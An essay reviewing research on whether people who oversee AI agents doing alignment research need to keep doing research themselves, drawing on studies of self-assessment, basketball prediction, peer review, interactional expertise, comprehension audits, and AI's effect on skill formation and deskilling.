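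Critics have mostly attacked the claim about self-ratings. An essay in Fortune (2023) objects that comparing people's guessed rank with their true rank grossly exaggerates how much the weakest overestimate themselves. In Kruger and Dunning's study of logical reasoning, the bottom quarter thought they had beaten 62% of the others, and the top quarter thought they had beaten 68%. Suppose every student had guessed that they had beaten 65% of the others. By definition, the bottom quarter beat 12.5% of test-takers on average and the top quarter 87.5%, so the weakest would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points and the strongest would underestimate themselves by 22.5. The pattern in the study would therefore appear even if both groups were equally ignorant of their own ability.

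This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the marking experiment, which compared the students' marks with real scores rather than with anyone's opinion of themselves. The experiment's weakness as evidence about research is that the grammar test was multiple choice, so the students were judging sentences both when they took the test and when they marked other people's. A student who picks a wrong answer will mark the same answer as right on someone else's test. The result shows that judging takes knowledge of the subject, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has to come from producing the work.

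Another experiment suggests that, in some subjects, people can become good judges of work by learning an explicit method, with hardly any practice at doing the work. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, then gave a random half of the students a training packet that took about ten minutes. Afterwards, all the students went through their own answers and said which were right. Among those who had scored in the bottom quarter, the trained students judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students.

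Kruger and Dunning also named fields in which people can judge work that they can't do themselves. Basketball coaches may understand the game very well without being able to dunk, and art appraisers can judge calligraphy without having the steady hand to produce it. These examples depend on physical skill, which matters little in alignment research. But research also takes more than knowledge, such as the patience to spend a week tracking down a bug, which a judge might not need.

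### Players who watch and watchers who don't play

Some people watch basketball for a living without playing it, so researchers can study the effects of watching and playing separately. For *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed films of free throws to ten players from the Italian professional league, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Each film stopped at one of ten points, between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds after it began. The viewers then said whether the ball would go in or miss, or that they didn't know.

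| Group | Right | Wrong | Didn't know | Right when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

(The last two columns follow from the percentages that Aglioti and colleagues report.)

The players did best before the ball had left the shooter's hands, apparently by reading the movement of the body. The coaches and journalists spent about as many hours a week watching basketball as the players spent training, but they were hardly more accurate than the students. They gave a prediction more often than the students did, and they were wrong more than four times as often as the players. They were also wrong more often than the students, although that difference was small enough to be chance. People worry about a similar pattern in overseers who follow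 a field without working in it, because familiarity may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

Aglioti and colleagues concluded that "seeing without doing" doesn't lead to excellence. The magazine The Psychologist went further in its summary of the study, writing that armchair expertise cannot replace "time currently spent on the court or field". The data don't support "currently". The five coaches had played basketball but had stopped 9.4 years earlier on average. Comparing their predictions with the journalists' could suggest whether the benefit of playing lasts after people stop, but the study reports only a combined result for the two groups, and five coaches would have been too few to tell anyway. The coaches and journalists were also nine years older than the players on average, and the coaches may never have been professionals, as the players were.

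Predicting a free throw is also very different from judging research. A free throw is over in a second or two, and the players seemed to be using their own motor systems to predict it. When Aglioti and colleagues stimulated viewers' brains with magnetic pulses, only the players' hand muscles responded differently to misses and successful shots, and only at the moment the ball left the hand. Someone reading a paper has hours to think and no body movements to watch.

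In *Why do leaders matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) used data from about 15,000 professional games in the United States and found that the best players tended to become the most successful coaches roughly 20 years later, with more wins and better playoff results. The coaches were no longer playing, so this is evidence that skill can remain useful long after someone stops practising it. But coaches do more than judge, and former stars may win partly because players respect them or want to join their teams.

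### Supervisors of scientists

Section heads in a laboratory are a closer comparison because they have to judge ideas. *The Drunkard's Search in Behavioral Science* (Farris, 1968) summarises a study of section heads at a NASA research centre that Farris and Frank Andrews had published a year earlier. The heads of the most innovative groups had strong technical skills, moderate skill with people and weak administrative skills. Groups whose heads lacked these skills were more innovative if the head gave them more freedom. Farris concluded, "if you lack the skills, don't meddle".

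A company can follow that advice with human scientists it trusts. The advice is less useful for automated alignment research, because an overseer who leaves the agents alone is not overseeing them.

Farris warned in the same talk against treating a correlation as a cause. In an experiment, he and Francis Lim told some leaders that their groups were highly productive. Those leaders then supervised less closely, and their groups found them more supportive. Success can thus change how leaders behave and what people think of them, and an innovative group may credit its head with more technical skill than the head has. Strong scientists may also choose to work for technically strong heads.

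Even if technical skill helps overseers, how much it helps may depend on their level in the organisation and their work environment. Farris cites Floyd Mann's view that technical skills matter most for first-level supervisors and least for people at the top. In alignment research, this would make skill at doing research more important for those who check individual experiments than for executives who decide whether to release a model. But executives still have to make a technical judgement about an overall safety assessment. *Supervisors in R & D laboratories*, a later study by Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso, found that supervisors' technical skills did less for their staff's performance where the work environment was more stimulating.

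### What predicts a good peer review?

Peer reviewers do almost the same job as an overseer checking a study, and the evidence that doing research makes them better at it is weak. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers to Subsequent Review Quality*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. These reviewers had written 2,856 reviews over four years, and the journal's editors had rated each one for quality.

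Leading a funded research project, a rough sign of being an active researcher, didn't predict better reviews. Nor did academic rank or formal training in statistics or critical appraisal. Reviewers did better if they worked in a university-operated hospital or had finished their training less than ten years before, but both factors predicted quality only weakly. Recently trained reviewers may have done better because skills go out of date, or just because younger reviewers put in more effort. Everyone in the sample was already an experienced reviewer, so the study doesn't show how someone who had never done research would perform. The editors also rated each review as a whole and didn't count the errors each reviewer caught.

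Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) counted the errors that reviewers caught, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Some reviewers then received training, in person or from a self-study package, but it helped only slightly. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

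Schroter and colleagues tested training, not research experience, so their results can't show how much worse non-researchers would have done. But they show that a leading journal's reviewers can miss most of the serious errors in a paper. If a single reviewer caught errors in agents' work at the same rate, they would miss the error in more than two-thirds of the studies with one serious error. Reviewers who can do the research themselves may catch more errors but still miss too many for their reviews to be relied on in decisions about dangerous systems.

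### Researchers who judged agents on their own questions

In the study closest to automated alignment research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that the researchers had already spent months answering. The questions were central to two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper on each question. An author of each original study then helped grade the result as a conference submission.

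Both papers failed, with the one on personas scoring 2 and the one on tables scoring 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering and had started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but they dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. In the study on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of those authors, called this "a huge leap". A second attempt at the same question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar faults.

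The agents also had an AI system review their drafts. In about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that practised human experts later raised. Both objected, for instance, that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied, but the experts treated this choice of data as one of the most damaging faults, while the AI reviews listed it among many minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again. Knowing which flaws are fatal to a paper is plausibly tacit knowledge, since a list of flaws doesn't show how serious each one is.

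But Kirgis and colleagues didn't show the papers to less practised people, such as researchers who had stopped running experiments or people who follow the field without working in it. Such people might well have rejected the papers too, because both broke the conference's page limit and the one on personas had no figures in its main text. Because both papers were poor, the study also can't show whether the experts would have recognised a good one. The experts also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

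It is also unclear which part of the experts' experience helped them. They were active researchers, but they had also spent months on the question they were judging. If those months were what helped, occasional practice on other problems would help overseers less, and nobody can spend months on every question that agents work on.

Before seeing any results, 12 of the study's co-authors, who work on AI research, evaluation or policy, predicted how the agents would do. Ten expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take, and they were right. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Seven of 11 expected the agents to cherry-pick their results or run analyses until something looked significant, but the agents gave up their more marketable claims and reported negative findings.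 Working in the field had given the co-authors only a partial sense of how agents fail, and reviewers may miss actual faults if they are looking for the wrong ones.

### Having done research and still doing it

Some overseers still do research, some used to, and some never have, and these studies only partly separate the three groups. A practice regime is meant to keep experienced researchers from becoming people who used to do research. Knowing whether it is worth the time would require comparing researchers who stopped with equally able ones who carried on, and none of these studies does that. Aglioti and colleagues grouped former players with journalists, Goodall and colleagues compared former players of different ability, and Kirgis and colleagues used only active researchers.

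The evidence that overseers need to have once had the skill is stronger than the evidence that they need to keep using it. Star basketball players made better coaches decades later, and none of the laser builders could learn from someone who had never built one. An alignment researcher who stopped running experiments this year is more like the former player than the journalist, and may remain a good judge for some time. How long is uncertain, because AI changes far faster than basketball. A coach can still use what he learnt on the court 20 years ago, but a researcher's sense of a normal result may come from models that nobody uses any more.

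It therefore seems more important for new overseers to do some research themselves than for experienced ones to keep doing it. This is harder to arrange than it used to be, because agents now do many of the well-specified experiments that newcomers would have learnt from. People may also be able to learn to judge research without doing it. The laser builders got much of what they needed from visits and telephone calls, and Collins later argued that people can learn to talk and judge like specialists by spending years in their company. He and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise.

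## Is it enough to understand the work without being able to produce it?

A middle position is that overseers might not need to be able to do alignment research themselves, as long as they understand it thoroughly. They would have to follow the work closely and talk to the people doing it, but they could skip the hands-on experiments that a practice regime would involve.

### Talking physics without doing it

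Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish between contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a field's work, and interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of its practitioners. Contributory experts have both, but Collins and Evans claim that someone can acquire the fluency alone. A person could learn what playing tennis involves by talking to players for long enough, without picking up a racket. Books and lectures wouldn't be enough, because they leave out tacit knowledge that people pick up through conversation.

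Collins and Evans think this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. The strongest version of their claim is that no test using only language could tell the most fluent outsider from a practitioner. They call this a conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

The idea came partly from Collins's fieldwork. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with physicists who search for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space and time) than with any other group. He couldn't do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their equipment, but he could discuss their physics with them.

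In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that the noise was low enough, and that a detector a hundred times longer would reach the necessary sensitivity through its length alone. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the full-size detectors needed to get enough light. It hadn't. He then asked whether some noise might depend on the detector's configuration. Barish answered, "Of course," but thought that removing such noise would only take hard work and that it was not a fundamental obstacle.

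Overseers should ask similar questions when an agent extrapolates from a small model to a large one. Collins had help with his questions, though, because he based his argument on that of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. He also concluded that his fluency didn't entitle him to a say in the decision, since Barish had to act on the judgement and take responsibility for it. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of the field's data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now call the attempt "futile".

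### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game. A judge puts written questions to a member of a group and to an outsider pretending to belong to it, then tries to tell them apart. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, apparently because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people.

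Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes playing the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two thought he was the physicist. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report on the game, Collins believes it shows that outsiders such as peer reviewers and science journalists can gain this kind of expertise.

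Someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, which helped Collins. The rules also helped him by banning mathematical questions, so he didn't have to show that he could follow a derivation. A reviewer may need to follow a derivation to find an error in it.

The game also left out a harder part of checking research, which is working out what to question. The physicist who wrote the questions had already decided what was worth asking, and the judges knew what a good answer looked like. When an overseer reads a new study, nobody points out the doubtful step. A person could answer every question about a deception benchmark correctly and still not think to check for a revealing file name.

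Collins repeated the game in 2015 with eight new questions. This version is more relevant to oversight because he also marked other people's answers. Collins answered the questions himself, as did three gravitational-wave specialists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32.

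| Who marked | Specialists' answers | Collins's answers | Other physicists' answers | Social scientists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different specialists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two physicists from unrelated specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

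The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as one another and well above the astronomers and astrophysicists. When Collins did the marking, he ranked the other three groups in the same order as the specialists did. The two physicists from unrelated specialties did worse as markers, so general scientific training was a poor substitute for knowing the field. On average they gave the specialists the highest marks but rated everyone else the same, and one of them marked almost at random.

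This is some evidence that people can judge answers in a field without being able to do its work. But the groups were tiny, Collins was testing his own theory on himself, and the questions had answers that specialists already knew. The two social scientists who knew his work also ranked the groups correctly, though they had spent far less time among physicists than he had. So ranking the answers may have been fairly easy, or some markers may have judged partly by style.

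### Fluency depends on people who do the work

Collins had been to only about one physics meeting a year for several years before the 2015 game, and this showed in his answers. One question was which sources of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought the main one was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. Even a shallow tunnel would reduce this effect. When he read the physicists' answers, he thought they were all wrong. His own answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect of wind was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. A detector would have to be much deeper to escape those ripples.

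An overseer with outdated knowledge might make the same kind of mistake and confidently reject a sound study. Collins thinks anyone who stops mixing with people in the field is bound to make such mistakes. He says a short conversation could have corrected most of his technical errors, but he had also lost track of whom to trust, which takes years to relearn. When the first gravitational-wave signal arrived in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people in the first two days and knew only about 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

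Knowing whom to trust matters because a bad paper can look respectable. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have found a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read the paper, because Weber had lost credibility with other physicists. Knowing whom to trust may help less with AI agents, since the same model can produce good and bad studies in the same confident style.

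Collins and Evans also argue that a field's language depends on some people doing its work. One person can learn about tennis just by talking to players, but if nobody played, there would be nothing to learn. They expect an individual's fluency to fade or become distorted without contact with practitioners, though they say this still needs testing. If they are right, an alignment team can include overseers who only talk about experiments, as long as some of their colleagues still run them. A team made up only of such overseers would be relying on what its members learnt when they did the work.

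Overseers could still talk to the agents, but nobody has shown that this would keep them fluent. Collins argued in the 1990s that computers can't be intelligent because they can't become members of a society, but he was writing long before today's language models. Clear explanations from the agents could also be a danger, because, as Collins and Evans warn, a clear account of some science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't.

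Following a field with great interest isn't enough either. Collins and Evans give the example of parents who came to believe that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents cared deeply, but without contact with the researchers they couldn't tell which papers to take seriously. An overseer who only reads agents' reports may have the same problem.

### Is talk a quicker way to learn?

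*The value of practice* (Ribeiro and Lima, 2016) raises a more basic objection to Collins and Evans, that talk can't give people a deep understanding of a practice at all. As Collins and Evans describe the critique in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016), how well people understand work depends on whether they have only heard about it, have also watched it, or have done it themselves. Part of the evidence was that trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Collins and Evans reply that this doesn't show whether longer and more intensive conversation would have worked as well. They agree that people learn more efficiently if they can see the work as well as hear about it.

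This dispute is hard to settle by observation, because people who do more of the work usually also talk more with others who do it. But efficiency matters a great deal for overseers. Collins had been immersed in his field for nearly ten years when he passed the original game, and a newcomer to alignment research could run a lot of experiments in that time. Even if practice isn't necessary, it may be the fastest way for newcomers to gain the understanding they need. Interactional expertise offers more to experienced researchers, who already have it and can perhaps maintain it through regular contact with colleagues who still run experiments.

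### Reading programs and writing them

Researchers have also compared understanding with producing in students learning to program. In *Relationships Between Reading, Tracing and Writing Skills in Introductory Programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) looked at how beginners did on exam questions that asked them to trace code (work out by hand what it does at each step), explain the overall purpose of a piece of code in plain English, or write code themselves. Students who were good at tracing and explaining tended to be good at writing too.

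Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009) found a similar pattern in *Further Evidence of a Relationship Between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills in Introductory Programming*. Students who couldn't trace code usually couldn't explain it, and those who wrote code reasonably well could usually do both. This suggests students tend to learn to read code before they can write it well, so people can understand at least some programs they couldn't have produced.

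But exam results show which skills go together, not how students acquired them. Practice at writing code may be part of what makes students better at reading it. Explaining what a short piece of code does is also much easier than noticing that a long experiment measures the wrong thing. And because the students were beginners, the results don't show what happens to experts who stop writing code but keep reading it.

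### A minimum of understanding

Two proposals from 2026 try to specify how much overseers must understand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding a person in a given role must keep for their oversight to be meaningful when AI does much of the work. Below it, the person can still approve results but can no longer judge them responsibly.

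Lin and colleagues say that overseers need three abilities, and that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

- **Verification:** trying to prove a result wrong, for example by finding a step that has no support but sounds convincing.
- **Reconstruction:** rebuilding the reasoning behind a result, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an AI-written summary.
- **Boundary awareness:** noticing when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping the work or referring it to someone else.

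In the earlier example, an agent reports that it halved deception in a small model. Verification would include checking for leaked test questions. Reconstruction would require the overseer to explain why the benchmark should measure lying and what else could have lowered the score. Boundary awareness would mean not treating the result as evidence about a far more capable model without further tests.

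Lin and colleagues say that overseers don't need to be able to do all the work by hand. A software developer, for instance, needn't memorise a language's syntax but must be able to reason about how a program might fail and which conditions must always hold while it runs. They suggest testing this by having developers walk through a program or diagnose planted bugs without AI help.

However, reconstruction takes much the same skill as production. To rebuild an experiment's reasoning unaided, an overseer has to know why someone would ask the question, which comparisons would answer it and how to interpret the outcome. That covers most of what a researcher does apart from writing and running the code. Lin and colleagues call the capacity for oversight "a perishable skill" and recommend regular drills without AI, with extra reconstruction practice when people's understanding slips. Under this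 proposal, overseers could give up writing code by hand but would still have to practise thinking through experiments.

Lin and colleagues' claim that there is a threshold is also uncertain. They argue that small losses of understanding go unnoticed while AI performs well, and that oversight then collapses when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they present no experiment showing that oversight fails suddenly rather than gradually, and they don't say what test score would mark the threshold. If the decline is gradual, there is no minimum for a laboratory to discover, so it has to decide how many missed errors it is willing to accept.

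### Examining the researchers

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to attach practical consequences to a minimum standard of understanding. An audit covers one "contribution", such as a completed experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for the whole contribution, however much of it AI did.

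Independent auditors choose a contribution and study its code, results and history without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, which leaves little time to cram. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the contributors explain what they did and why, what they found, and how the work could fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors look for evidence that the contributors understood the work when they approved it, and follow up on answers that seem weak or rehearsed.

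How much the contributors have to understand depends on the subject. They need a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed. They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results, and must show that they considered them properly. They need only a limited understanding of the model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, because often nobody in the industry can explain these.

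These levels suit engineering better than alignment research. In a study of deception, the most important question may be what the results mean, but the audit sets a lower standard for understanding this than for understanding how the software works. Interpretability research studies the model's internal workings. The auditors can't reasonably demand explanations that nobody has, but a team could then pass the audit without knowing whether its main conclusion is true.

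The contribution passes if its team shows acceptable understanding of every part the auditors examine. If the team has a gap in a less important part, the auditors can give a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it. The contribution fails if the team has a single critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in something important. The company must then pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release systems, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

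Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with a fictional team whose software trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, the leader wrongly says the software leaves it out of the ranking. The software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could rank first. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every code change.

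### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can examine only a sample of a company's work. Suppose that a fraction q of all contributions would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random then passes with probability 1 − q. If the results are independent, n contributions all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure is just under 99% with 16 audits and 99.2% with 17. The same formula gives the other sample sizes that Bodkin and colleagues list:

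| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore almost certainly reveal that a company's researchers had widely stopped understanding their work. But if only 1% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have about a 16% chance of finding one, and auditors would need 459 for a 99% chance. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when failures are rare, auditors should also look for warning signs, such as a team that produces far more code while its reviewers comment less.

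The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they noticed only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 to have a 99% chance of finding a failure when 25% of contributions should fail. Finding one failure also doesn't reveal where the others are. A company that audited 17 of its 1,000 quarterly contributions would leave 983 unaudited.

### Passing an audit with a flawed study

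Someone who passes an audit could still miss a subtle flaw, and Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example. An engineer is testing a model the company is about to release, and its score on one benchmark swings by six points. The engineer lists three possible causes, then repeats the test with a new random seed on a different machine. The second result looks normal, so the engineer reports it and leaves out the first. When the auditors ask for a justification, the engineer admits to having none.

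The engineer passes the audit, even though a normal result on the second attempt doesn't show that the first was wrong. The auditors recommend more rigour in future, but they treat the mistake as an error of scientific judgement, not a lack of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues want to keep the two separate so that audits clearly show when understanding declines and people have less reason to hide mistakes. But an overseer of alignment research also has to catch errors of scientific judgement, and an audit of whether people understand what they approved can't show whether they were right to approve it.

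Audits are also untried. Bodkin and colleagues call for a pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company, in which two auditors would grade each team separately to see whether their grades agree. They concede that if the pilot found few gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were missing the problems. Auditors could get a clearer answer by also giving researchers studies with planted flaws, much as Lin and colleagues suggest planting bugs in software. They could then count how many flaws people found and compare researchers who still run experiments with those who only follow the work.

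The scheme depends on auditors who can tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible. Bodkin and colleagues want them to be as technically qualified as experts in the subject, and to base their grades on their own understanding rather than an AI system's. AI companies and outside auditing organisations would probably have to recruit many of these auditors from among researchers. If most researchers spend years supervising agents without running experiments, fewer people may be qualified to conduct the audits.

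## Does the ability to check fade when people stop producing?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise her argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on. This leaves them badly prepared for their remaining job, which is to step in when something goes wrong.

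If agents ran every experiment, overseers of alignment research would be in a similar position. They might approve a long run of sound studies and then have to notice the one that measures the wrong thing. But an operator who takes over a machine by hand needs the skill that has gone unused, while an overseer would still practice checking every week by judging finished studies. Overseers would lose their practice at producing studies, so Bainbridge's argument applies to them only if checking draws on skills that people keep up by producing, or if AI also takes over part of the checking.

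### An experiment on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how programmers' ability to read and debug code changes when AI writes some of it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

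Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the programmers a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on debugging (finding out why code fails), reading code, and the concepts behind the library. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the study that these are the skills people most need to oversee AI-written code.

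The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the quiz's total points, although Shen and Tamkin call the gap 17% and Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The standardised difference was 0.738 (p = 0.01). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI outscored about 77% of the AI group. Because the groups were small, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 7 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

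The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read plenty of code, but the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so by fixing them programmers learned material that was later on the quiz.

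This breakdown is weak evidence because Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned it, they report it only in a chart, and the 14 questions include just a few of each type. If it holds up, though, it is bad news for overseers who only read. Reading agents' studies all day gives them practice at reading but little practice at working out why an experiment failed, which is closer to what a checker has to do.

### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

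Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
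| Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The people who asked only about concepts were also the second fastest of the six groups, so learning the library didn't take them much extra time.

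However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were tiny. Better or more curious programmers may have asked more about concepts and would have scored well anyway. So Anthropic does not claim in its summary that how people used AI affected how much they learnt.

Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. This fits Lin and colleagues' view that overseers can give up writing code by hand as long as they keep practising the reasoning. Having researchers type out routine code for practice would probably waste their time, but having them work out why a training run failed might be worthwhile.

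The pilot studies suggest that any such regime would be hard to enforce. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After Shen and Tamkin made the rules stricter, about a quarter still did. They eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure people complied. The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio, and alignment researchers might be more conscientious. But researchers would also be under more pressure to get their work done, so a laboratory couldn't assume that they would avoid AI during the hours it set aside for unaided work.

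### Learning a new skill and losing an old one

Everyone in this experiment started out knowing nothing about Trio. The AI group learnt less of it, but nobody lost a skill they already had. Tom Smykowski, a commentator quoted by InfoQ (2026), wrote that the study shows how AI affects "learning things that are new to you", not how it affects programmers in general. Anthropic draws a similar distinction. Its earlier research found that AI could cut the time for some tasks by 80% when people already had the skills, so AI may speed up familiar work while making it harder to learn anything new.

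The experiment is therefore most relevant to newcomers, who may now learn to run alignment experiments with an agent's help. But it has some relevance to experienced researchers too. Although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Alignment methods also change quickly, and a senior researcher who hands each new method to an agent may never learn it properly. That researcher would keep their old skills but become a worse judge of current work, much as Collins did when he relied on what physicists had believed about wind ten years earlier.

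Experiments with other tasks have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people access to an AI assistant. Access raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they worked without it. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

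In these trials, as in Shen and Tamkin's recordings, people learned more when AI helped them think than when it did the task for them. But people in both chose for themselves whether to ask for explanations or answers, which weakens the evidence. Even if asking for explanations does help people learn, it may not be enough to keep up a skill for years.

### Experts who worked with AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors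 found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so AI may not have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to rule out these explanations. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but less attentive when AI was switched off.

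The doctors also hadn't stopped performing colonoscopies. AI had been helping them look for growths, which is a form of checking. The closest parallel in alignment research is a reviewer who relies on AI to point out flaws in studies and then has to review one without it. So the Polish result is a warning about AI-assisted review more than about agents running the experiments.

None of these studies measured how well experienced researchers check other people's work after they stop producing their own, which is the ability a practice regime is supposed to protect. Anyone who says how fast that ability fades, or that it doesn't fade, is extrapolating from beginners or from other professions.

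### What Anthropic's staff reported

People who use AI for much of their work can at least report what they have noticed. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it.

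Some employees worried that using Claude might weaken the deeper skills they needed for writing and criticising code, leaving them less able to give Claude the supervision it needs. One employee said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something."

A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Only someone with experience and judgement would have recognised the problem. An overseer of alignment research may face the same difficulty with a study that is clever, well presented and wrong.

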